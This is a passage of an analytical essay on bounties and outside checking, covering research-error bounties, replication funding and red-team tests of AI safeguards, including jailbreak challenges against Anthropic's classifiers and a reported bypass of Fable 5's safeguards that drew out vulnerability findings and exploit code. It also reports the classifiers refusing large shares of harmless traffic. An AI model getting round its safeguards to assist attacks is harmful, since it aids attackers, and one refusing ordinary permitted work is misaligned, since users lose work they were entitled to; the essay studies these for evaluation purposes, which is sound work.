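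Anthropic has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Some safety information would help people who want to misuse its models, and details of its computing power or training methods would help competitors. Publishing those details could also make the world less safe if competitors used them to build more powerful models sooner. But the company decides what to remove, and it could call almost anything embarrassing "commercially sensitive".

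Cotra argues that the science is too young for anyone to rely on an expert's private judgement, so more evidence should be published. When an accountant signs off on a company's books, readers know roughly which rules the accountant applied. Readers have no such rules for judging whether a model is secretly misaligned, so they need to see the reasoning and the evidence.

A third party could at least check the developer's redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A developer could go further and let an arbiter with no other role in the assessment overrule redactions that hide a weakness without protecting a real secret. The arbiter would need to read only the disputed passages, which would take little work compared with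 the assessment itself.

### Protection for outsiders

A company may close an outside researcher's account or threaten legal action if she has no contract, because testing whether a model will give dangerous answers looks much like an attack. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rules designed to stop misuse were also discouraging honest research. They asked the major developers for a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one to protect it from account suspensions.

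Suppose a researcher uses a model for her work and would lose $5,000 if the company closed her account. If testing the model for jailbreaks carries a 10% chance of closure, her expected loss is $500, not counting any legal risk. Since most jailbreaks earn nothing, she has a good reason not to test the model. A promise not to punish her for testing would require no reward payments and could lead to more checking than a small bounty would.

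An attacker could claim to be doing research, so a company could reasonably protect only people who follow published rules, such as reporting a finding promptly, keeping dangerous answers private and leaving other users' data alone. Those rules should not depend on whether the company likes the result.

In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A checker who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with one developer may be unable to warn the others.

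Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for about three decades. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and greatly sped up companies' repairs. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helped establish the usual practice, in which the finder, the affected companies and sometimes a coordinator agree on how to handle a flaw before the details become public. This is harder with AI models, partly because a company may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely, which leaves no obvious date for publishing the details.

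Developers have since adopted parts of these proposals. The bounties at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give outsiders an approved way to report some flaws, and some companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These measures mostly help people whom a company has invited or whose findings fall within its rules, and they offer much less to someone who happens to find a jailbreak that no bounty covers.

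Non-disclosure agreements could also be narrower. A company has good reason to keep secret a working method for extracting weapons information, but less reason to stop the checker from saying that she defeated a named model's safeguards on a certain date. An agreement could keep the method secret indefinitely and let her publish that statement after 90 days.

### Planting an error and splitting the bounty

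In the comments on *The ERROR project*, an anonymous reader asked whether an author could make a mistake on purpose, tip off a friend and share the reward. Malte Elson replied that ERROR reviews only papers that have already had an impact. He called it a bad trade for an author to hide an error and hope the paper became influential, for a few thousand francs. Another project leader added that ERROR's rules for choosing papers and checkers would make the scheme even harder.

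A rough calculation supports them. The friend could earn at most 3,500 francs, the highest fee plus the bonus for a retraction. Suppose the paper has a 1% chance of becoming influential enough for ERROR to select it, and the friend then has a one-in-40 chance of becoming the checker. The plot would bring in an average of 3,500 × 0.01 × 0.025, or less than one franc. To collect the money, the author would also have to give up a successful paper.

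The reader replied that he had meant new papers that attract attention quickly, or schemes that pay for checking before publication. ERROR's side told him he was being unclear and didn't really address this objection, though it is better than the first. An author can correct an unpublished draft without embarrassment, and nobody has to wait for citations. In an open bounty, nobody has to select the friend either.

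Suppose a funder offers €200 for each error that changes a conclusion in an unpublished draft. An author plants five and a friend reports them the same afternoon. They split €1,000, the author restores the correct version and the paper may even look better for having passed a check. In general, the plot pays when

(chance that the accomplice collects) × reward > cost to the author of having made the error.

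Under ERROR, an author has little to gain from planting an error and much to lose when it is found. A bounty on drafts can reverse this, especially if it pays for errors that look like ordinary carelessness. Ruben Arslan's bounty on his own drafts avoided the problem because the payouts came from his own budget. In the Red Team Challenge, critics were chosen at random and bonuses went to charity, so an accomplice had little to gain. A funder that wants to pay for errors in drafts should copy at least one of these protections.

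Software sponsors have the same problem when they pay for flaws in code that outsiders contribute. They can look up who wrote the faulty lines and refuse to pay that person, but they may not know whether the person reporting the flaw is a friend of whoever wrote it. Paying only for flaws in code published before the bounty was announced would prevent people from planting flaws to collect it, but new code would not be covered.

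For published papers, a bribe to overlook an error is probably a bigger danger than a planted error. A researcher whose next job depends on a paper might pay a checker 5,000 francs, twice ERROR's largest bonus, for a clean report. ERROR makes this harder by choosing the checker itself and posting the report online, but readers can't easily see what a checker has left out. As in the Gujarat scheme, ERROR could have a second person recheck a random fifth of its reviews. For 100 papers, that would mean 20 more fees of up to 1,000 francs each, or at most 8% of the budget.

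## Judging what it means when no flaw is found

A null result is a round of paid checking that finds no flaw eligible for payment. Even an honest checker can miss a flaw, so how reassuring a null result should be depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 products contain a serious flaw. A search that catches such a flaw 80% of the time finds 40 of them. The other 60 products come out clean, but 10 of those are flawed, so a clean product still has a 17% chance of containing a flaw. A search that works only 20% of the time finds 10 flaws and leaves 40 among 90 clean products, or 44%. In general, if q is the chance that a flaw exists before anyone looks, and s is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that a flaw exists after a null result is

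q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the search misses it, and the denominator is the total chance that the search finds no flaw.

The sponsor of an open bounty often has little idea what s is, because people who search and find nothing rarely report it, as Knuth found with his hardest exercises. If nobody searched, s is zero and the null result is no evidence that the work is free of flaws.

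The starting estimate, q, matters too. If q is 0.9 and a search that would catch an existing flaw 80% of the time finds nothing, there is still a 64% chance that a flaw exists. Every model in Gray Swan's 2025 contest failed repeatedly, so anyone testing a new model's safeguards should probably start with a high q. People may never agree on q, but a sponsor can take steps to measure s.

### Planting known flaws

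The most direct method is to plant flaws and count how many the checkers find. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this in 2008 with more than 600 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, adding nine major and five minor errors to three reports of clinical trials. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* also puts the average at 2.6. In an earlier study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer found more than five.

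Reviewers caught an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or about 29%. At that rate, if a paper has a 50% chance of containing one such error and one reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls only to 42%.

Three reviewers working independently would catch 64% of the errors if every error were equally hard to spot, but some errors are harder than others. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that 50% of reviewers notice each obvious error but only 8% notice each subtle one. The average is still 29%, but three reviewers would now catch 88% of the obvious errors and 22% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. For a sponsor worried about subtle errors, the relevant figure is 22%.

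The planted flaws therefore have to resemble the ones the sponsor fears. That is difficult, because nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. It is often safer to use a real flaw that the sponsor has already repaired. An AI company could give a new red team an older copy of its safeguards that still has a known weakness, and see whether the team finds it. ERROR could similarly mix a few papers with known errors into those it sends to checkers. Ten such papers would cost at most 10,000 francs in basic fees, or 4% of its budget.

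### Comparing two teams

A sponsor can also have two teams search the same product separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 6 on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%, so it probably found about 30% of all the flaws. If its 15 flaws are 30% of the total, the total is 50. In general, the estimate is

(first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws that both found.

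Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 4 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 75, and with 9 it would have been 33.

The estimate is also likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws, which each team finds 60% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 5% of the time. Each team would find about 14 flaws, and about 7 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be roughly 27, but the true number is 60. If the teams have different specialities, the estimate can instead be too high, because they may find few of the same flaws even when together they have found nearly all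 of them.

When both teams find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. If they found minor flaws but no severe ones, the overlap in minor flaws can still help show how likely they were to catch a severe one. If the second team caught only 30% of the first team's minor flaws, it probably had no better than a 30% chance of catching a severe flaw, since severe flaws are usually harder to find. A sponsor that already pays a second team to repeat some of the first team's work can make this comparison at almost no extra cost.

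### Following the discovery curve

A sponsor with only one group of checkers can plot the number of flaws found against the effort spent. If the curve flattens, there may be few flaws left, or the checkers may have run out of ideas or moved on to other work.

Maillart and colleagues examined rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. After that the rate fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme would get about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. If the rate kept falling this way, the total would never level off, and a third year of checking would add about 28% to what the first two years had found.

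Individual checkers slowed down much faster. Later flaws paid more, but the chance of finding another fell more quickly than the reward rose. A checker's expected reward for her tenth flaw in a programme was roughly a third of that for her first. Checkers did better by moving to a new programme, and many moved. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme, so a sponsor's reports may slow because a competitor has opened a bounty.

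But programmes with twice as many checkers received about 2.1 times as many valid reports. Maillart and colleagues suggest this is because each person has a particular mix of skills and habits, finds the flaws that mix can reveal, and then struggles to find more. They advise sponsors to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. GitHub's new price list does the opposite by reserving the best rewards for proven checkers.

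The evidence for using a bigger crowd is only a correlation. A famous product, or one with many flaws, may attract more checkers and also produce more reports. Still, the correlation is some evidence for the value of variety among checkers, which Gal-Or and colleagues' basic model leaves out. A thousand hours from 100 people is probably a better search than a thousand hours from five, so readers need to know the number of checkers as well as the total hours a sponsor reports.

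### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI systems that read users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous content. For the first large test, Anthropic and HackerOne chose 405 people from 800 applicants and asked them to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months.

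Anthropic estimated the effort from usage logs, which it calibrated by paying participants $50 to report their hours. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Because people may overstate their hours, the company sensibly used "over 3,000" hours in its summary.

The result was null only by the strictest standard. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. In nine of the 113 reports, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In none did it answer more than five in full detail. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Anthropic published the partial results, so readers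 can apply a different standard.

One report did seem to answer everything. Anthropic traced it to an installation fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it, and did not count the report as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair if the claim is about the classifiers alone, but an attacker wouldn't have cared which part had failed. The fault also served, by accident, the same purpose as a planted flaw, and at least one participant found it.

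Anthropic could not have sold the system, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A model that refused everything would have produced a null result.

In a public challenge that followed in February 2025, entrants had to pass eight levels, each with one forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists a $20,000 prize for the first person to pass them all with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 for the first to do so with several. Four teams succeeded. HackerOne says one used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks.

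| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | More than 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

By the time of the challenge, Anthropic had developed a version of the system whose classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The Decoder (2025) presented the challenge as a further test of that system. In automated tests, the new version had blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own, but people still beat the public version within a week.

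The challenge doesn't prove the first result wrong, because too much had changed between the two tests. The public version seems to have been much more permissive. It was also easier to beat eight questions than ten. A prompt with an independent 80% chance on each question would succeed on all eight 17% of the time, but on all ten only 11% of the time. The challenge brought in more people, who could see at each level whether they had succeeded, while invited participants usually had one retry after getting feedback on a report. Still, anyone who had taken the first result as evidence about a usable product would have been misled.

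Even for the prototype, 4,720 hours doesn't translate directly into a value of s. If it takes T hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour, a search of h hours succeeds with probability

s = 1 − e^(−h/T).

The invited bounty had a 79% chance of success if T is 3,000 hours, but only 21% if T is 20,000 hours. These chances nearly match those of the strong and weak searches at the start of this section.

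We can also use the formula to estimate how easy the jailbreak could have been to find. A search lasting three times T has a 95% chance of success, so after a null result we can be fairly confident that T is more than h/3. For a 4,720-hour search, that is about 1,600 hours, or 40 people working for a week. The null result was decent evidence against a jailbreak that one clever person could find in a month, but weak evidence against one that a well-funded group could find.

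This is often a better way to read a null result on jailbreaks, since few people believe that any model is unbreakable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. If q is close to 1, testing can show roughly how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, but not that none exists.

Anthropic has since brought in more separate groups. In January 2026, it thanked HackerOne's red-teamers, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the nonprofit FAR.AI for their help with the classifiers' successor.

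### What testers had found before Fable 5's launch

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, went only to selected partners. The model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any before it, so Fable 5 had classifiers that passed most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announces that an outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The company's longer *System Card* (2026) describes several outside tests, most of which used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's.

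| Tester | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Two efforts of about five days each | One working attack on a Firefox flaw, some simpler tasks |
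| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | None |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known techniques | None |

The announcement was accurate, since no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and it mentioned that the UK institute had made progress towards one. But by the rule above, 1,000 hours without success rules out only jailbreaks that take less than about 330 hours to find, or eight weeks of one person's full-time work.

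The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested the final safeguards. The partner got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks, but the institute found a way to get them within a few hours. The partner had used publicly available techniques, which Anthropic had presumably prepared for. If Anthropic had hired only the partner, it would have seen no failures on these requests and learned little about what a skilled team could do.

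Anthropic listed several weaknesses in the bounties. Participants couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, so they couldn't fully automate their attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers stopped them, although a real attacker might be able to do both. Identity checks and a short timetable kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself low. Anthropic continued the private bounty partly as hourly paid work because it was so difficult that participants might otherwise have lost interest, as the participation condition would predict for a well-defended target.

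### Three days after launch

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, according to Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

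Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding because less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If this argument is right, the bypass would score 0 on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards.

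The bypass also fell in an area where Anthropic had expected some failures. As a safety margin, it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would unlock those and not the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Outside cybersecurity experts had also urged the government to lift the ban by 15 June, according to coverage listed in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

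The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on hard targets, because the demonstration used easy ones. Anthropic or the government could test this by running the method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete and publishing the success rate. Most of the public argument that the bypass is weak also comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from getting its product back.

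The bypass is consistent with the earlier tests if they are taken to show only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic said was still true on 30 June. It did show that the safeguards don't stop every request they are meant to stop, but Anthropic had not claimed that they do. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks had described such protections as "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

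### What changed before access returned

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the rest, the model might give some information but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Security researchers had already complained at launch that the model rejected almost anything related to their field.

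Blocking a known technique 99% of the time shows that the repair worked, but it adds little evidence about unreported techniques. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Earlier access and the new HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks could raise s in later tests.

The definition of a flaw then changed again. Anthropic says a later version, Fable 5.1, allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code, so some behaviour that counted as a bypass in June may now be permitted. If a bounty on the newer model receives fewer reports, this could be partly because fewer things count as flaws.

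### What a sponsor should publish

A company that says "nobody broke our safeguards in 1,000 hours" has given readers one of the numbers they need. To let them estimate s and decide what the result applies to, it should also publish:

- **The claim and the version.** Readers need the exact test, the date and every known difference between the system tested and the one on sale. Most of the effort reported for Fable 5 went into attacks on a different model.
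- **The people and their hours.** The number who actively searched matters more than the number invited. Anthropic gave both for the invited bounty, along with a range for the hours. For Fable 5's private bounty it gave only the number of submissions.
- **Access, pay and feedback.** A checker who can't automate her attack or retry from an earlier point is a poor stand-in for an attacker who can.
- **Near misses and excluded reports.** A round in which the best entry answered nine questions out of ten is very different from one in which nobody answered any. If the sponsor rejects an apparent success, it should explain why.
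- **The rate of harmless refusals.** Without it, readers can't distinguish a well-aimed safeguard from one that blocks nearly everything.
- **A measured detection rate.** The sponsor should report how many planted or previously repaired flaws the checkers found, or how far two teams' findings overlapped.

The last of these would help most in interpreting a null result, and it need not cost much. A red team that charges $100 an hour and spends 40 hours on an older version with ten known weaknesses would cost $4,000. If the team finds eight of the ten, the sponsor has some basis for estimating s at 80% for weaknesses of that kind, although with only ten the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

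The sponsor should also announce each round before it starts. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of finding a product's flaw. A sponsor that runs four rounds has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Readers who see only that result would think the product had passed, even though another round may have found the flaw.

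## Whether bounties can correct funders' neglect of checking

A posted price makes checking a paid job, which is the best argument for bounties on research errors. Under terms like ERROR's, Thomas Herndon could have earned a fee for checking Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and a bonus for the mistake he found. A price also lets a funder compare the cost of finding an error with the cost of leaving it in place. Elson and colleagues made measuring the ratio of these costs one of ERROR's two main goals. Ian Hussey told Nature that he expects more meaningful discoveries per dollar if some research money goes to systematic checking.

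But a bounty only increases the supply of checking, and somebody still has to choose to pay for it. Google pays for flaws in Chrome because it bears part of the damage they cause. In the simple model, even a company that bears all the damage does best by offering a bounty of half its loss. A research funder has less at stake in any one paper, because it has already spent the grant and other funders will pay for much of the later work that relies on the result.

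Suppose a check costs $2,500 and would save an average of $10,000 in later research spending. A funder that pays for a fifth of the later research saves $2,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the check, although the field would get back four times the cost. A funder that pays for 60% of it saves $6,000 and should buy the check. But the check may expose a major error in work that this funder chose and publicised. If there is a 12.5% chance of that, and the funder would pay $50,000 to avoid the embarrassment, the expected cost of the embarrassment is $6,250, which is more than the $6,000 the funder would save.

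Companies do check research when their own money depends on it. Researchers at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 breakthrough papers that it might have based new projects on, and only six held up. *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by three staff members of the Dutch Research Council, describes the case. Such a company has the same reason to check as Google, but it gains little by telling its competitors what it found. If five companies are interested in the same paper, each may pay to discover the same flaw.

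### What funders spend on checking

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest research funder, has a budget of $47.2 billion a year. On its *Replication Prize* page, the NIH acknowledges that research culture "favors unique and positive results" and that journals publish fewer replications than original studies. In 2026 it planned R3PEATS, a five-year programme to make research more reliable. The first version, described in NIH's *R3PEATS*, allotted more than half of the money to centres that would repeat important studies. The version presented in May, described in *R3PEATS* (2026), allotted them less than half, and the final version allotted them nothing.

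| Version | Total over five years | For replication centres |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $175 million | $100 million |
| May 2026 | $161.7 million | $74.4 million |
| September 2026 | $174 million | None |

The September figures come from Aaron Brown's opinion piece in Reason, *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026). He calculates that the programme will use 0.07% of NIH's budget. The largest sums are $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", $44.75 million for "network and community" and $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects". Brown's headline is a prediction, and some of that work may well test published claims, but NIH has earmarked no money for repeating published studies.

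Brown blames NIH's Council of Councils, an advisory body that he says consists largely of NIH-funded researchers. Its members worried that a small group would choose which studies to repeat and that replications could discourage innovative research. In NIH's milder account, the council was enthusiastic about the aims in January but wanted more detail and a role for individual laboratories. In May, according to FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026), the council still feared that the plan would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the judge of which findings are strong. The plan was back on the agenda for a vote on 10 September, according to NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026).

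The worries about who selects the papers and who judges the results are reasonable, but NIH could have addressed the first by drawing papers at random from those that many researchers rely on, and the second by hiring an outside arbiter. Dropping the centres also protected the council's members from having their work checked. Few people would volunteer for an audit on behalf of their whole profession, though the minutes can't show how much this mattered to the members.

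Earlier spending was smaller still. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a presentation to the council, lists past results that include two centres for validating 11 projects from the agency's autism research programme, and eight replication projects completed by one contractor. The Dutch Research Council, the first national funder to offer replication grants, began with a €3 million pilot, according to *NWO pilot project will fund €3.000.000 worth of replication research* (2016) by Lakens, who helped bring the pilot about.

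All funders together spent somewhere between $10 million and $100 million on biomedical replication in the past decade, judging by figures in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has suggested spending at least 20% of NIH's budget on replication. The paper puts that at almost $10 billion a year, or 100 to 1,000 times what funders had spent over the whole decade.

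The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the largest recent effort to repeat social science studies. It gave $7.6 million to a project in which the Center for Open Science repeated studies from 164 papers, or about $46,000 a paper. According to Brown, 49% held up. DARPA may have paid for this because a defence agency that wants to use social science in its decisions has something to lose if the findings are wrong.

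### When a check pays for itself

Let k be the cost of checking a paper, e the chance that it contains a major error and s the chance that the check finds the error. D is the later research spending that relies on the paper, and a is the share of that spending that a correction would save. On average, the check pays for itself if

e × s × a × D > k.

ERROR budgets 2,500 francs a paper. Its checks might find half of the major errors, and a correction might save a fifth of the later spending, D. On those assumptions, if 5% of papers contain a major error, D must exceed 2,500 / (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 500,000 francs, for checking to save more than it costs. If 25% do, D must exceed 100,000 francs.

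IFP offers some evidence on the error rate from 110 Institute for Replication reports. Reanalysis completely overturned a paper's conclusions in about 3.5% of cases and substantially weakened them in another 16.5%. IFP counts half of the weakened papers and gets a rate of about 11%. Because the checkers found these errors, the 11% corresponds to e × s. With a still at a fifth, D has to exceed about 114,000 francs, or $132,000. That is less than half of the $300,000 that IFP estimates NIH spends to produce one paper.

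Most papers that cite a study don't rely on it that heavily, though. Over 15 years, the median paper in biology or medicine collects about 50 citations. IFP draws on a survey in which researchers said how much each reference had influenced them. For a paper with 50 citations, about 7.5% of the citing papers owed it a core part of their work and another 2% owed it the whole project. IFP assumes that, without the cited paper, the first group would have changed direction by 25% and the second by 85%. An average citation therefore represents

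0.075 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.85 ≈ 0.036

of a later paper, or about $10,700 of research. Three years after publication, roughly 39 of the 50 citations are still to come, so D is about $420,000.

IFP then estimates the value of repeating a study from scratch, which it expects to cost $75,000. The table gives its estimates for three papers, each three years old.

| Paper | Citations over 15 years | Chance of overturning it | Saved per dollar spent |
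|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 11% | $0.16 |
| Influential, slightly doubtful | 200 | 20% | $1.36 |
| Very influential, widely doubted | 600 | 33% | $7.77 |

Repeating the typical study would cost $75,000 and save only about $12,000. But if somebody could find the same errors by checking the data and code for 2,500 francs, or about $2,900, the check would save about $4 for every dollar spent. ERROR has had trouble recruiting checkers, and there is room to offer them more, since a check would still save more than it cost at $10,000. Cheap checks are therefore the better choice wherever the data and code are available, but in biomedicine they often aren't. Reanalysis also can't reveal that a laboratory contaminated its cells.

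Early checks are also worth more, because a correction can save only money that nobody has spent yet. If a funder waits to check the influential paper in the table until it is six years old, the return falls from $1.36 to 71 cents. ERROR picks papers that are already influential, which avoids wasting checks on work nobody reads, but by then some of the damage is done. IFP recommends looking for recent papers that seem likely to attract many citations.

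The value of a check also depends on what follows it. IFP assumes that citations fall by about 10% in the first year after a failed replication and by 35% after a few years. It assumes that after a retraction they fall by about 60% almost at once and eventually by 80% or more. ERROR can't force a retraction, so if an editor ignores a sound report, a funder may get less than half the benefit it paid for.

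Elson and colleagues list four kinds of cost that an analysis of ERROR has to count, and each one has a place in the formula:

- Running costs, such as fees and staff, make up k.
- Counterfactual costs come from papers that stay in the literature without a deliberate check. Some of their errors would come to light anyway, so s should include only errors that the check finds sooner or that nobody else would find.
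- Consequential costs include later grants for work that builds on the flawed research. They make up most of D.
- Opportunity costs are the ideas that researchers didn't pursue because they were following the flawed one. The formula counts these only if a franc saved is worth exactly a franc of other research.

Adding the money spent on wasted research to the value of the project it could have funded counts the loss twice. Elson's remark to Nature that funders "pay doubly" for an error counts both. Suppose a funder spends 100,000 francs on a dead end when another project would have produced knowledge worth 150,000. The error has cost it 150,000 francs, the value of what it gave up, not 250,000, because it would have spent the 100,000 either way.

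The formula also leaves out people who are not researchers. IFP points to the DECREASE trials, fraudulent studies that made a harmful pre-surgery treatment look beneficial and may have led to tens of thousands of deaths. Checking such a paper could be worth the money even if no later research relied on it. But patients are scattered and can't know which paper to worry about, so they can't realistically pay for the check themselves.

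### Relying on voluntary funding

Donors who care about patients can pay for checks like these. The Medical Evidence Project looks for flawed or fake medical studies that have influenced health guidelines. It has a two-year, $900,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and a core team of up to five investigators, according to Gizmodo's *Million-Dollar Project Aims to Expose Bad Medical Research*. It also has a tip line for whistleblowers, according to Politico's *Meet science’s new fraud fighter*. In effect, Open Philanthropy pays a red team for its time and lets outsiders suggest targets. James Heathers, who leads the project, wrote as jamesclaims in *Introducing the Medical Evidence Project* that he thought it was one of the first formally funded projects of its kind.

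If the whole grant went on five salaries, it would cover $90,000 a year for each investigator, so it pays for little more than a small team. The team's targets are well chosen, since a guideline that relies on one bad trial can lead to thousands of bad treatments. But the team will need a new grant after two years, and voluntary funding can stop, as it did for Node.js's bounty.

NIH's first replication scheme, in 2024, had a different problem, which was that it apparently offered its $50,000 a study only to researchers who wanted someone to repeat their own work. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* criticized this restriction. Scientists who volunteer are presumably confident in their results, so their papers are not the ones that most need checking. NIH's *Funded Research* lists eight projects, ranging from gene editing in monkeys to screening for eye disease,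 and names Emory University as the contractor.

The agency then paid for ideas through its Replication Prize. The winners, announced in May (NIH, 2026), had identified important research in need of replication or shown how they build replication into their own work. A list of influential but doubtful papers is useful, and people who work in a field are best placed to write it, but NIH still has to pay somebody to repeat the studies.

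Voluntary funders can also leave each other to pay for checking. In 2017 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Undark (*Go Forth and Replicate*) that the financial need was smaller in the United States because private foundations had "sort of stepped into this space". A foundation could equally argue that replication is the government's job, since the government paid for most of the original studies. If each relied on the other, both would be acting sensibly from their own point of view, but the papers would go unchecked.

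### A fixed share of every grant

A funder could set aside a fixed share of every grant for checking before anyone knows which papers will need it, instead of deciding case by case. Scientists would then have little reason to take a check as an accusation, because everyone would have paid into the same fund under the same rules.

IFP's figures give a rough idea of what share of funding should go to checking. It estimates that repeating about 7% of NIH-funded papers, or roughly 9,000 a year, would save at least $1.50 for each dollar spent. At $75,000 each, this would cost $675 million a year, about 19 times the yearly budget of R3PEATS. IFP puts this at 1.4% of NIH's whole budget, but it is 1.7% of the $39 billion a year that IFP assumes goes to research.

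A typical large NIH grant provides $2.4 million over four years and produces about eight papers. A 1.7% share is about $41,500, or $5,200 a paper. That would pay to check every paper's data and code at ERROR's rates, with some money left over, or to completely repeat about one paper in 14.

Kennedy's proposal to spend 20% of NIH's budget on repeating studies would be far too much. At IFP's price, it would fund about 126,000 repeats a year, almost one for each of the 130,000 papers that NIH funds. IFP estimates that only about 10% of those papers would be worth the cost of repeating, so most of the money would produce more if NIH spent it on new research.

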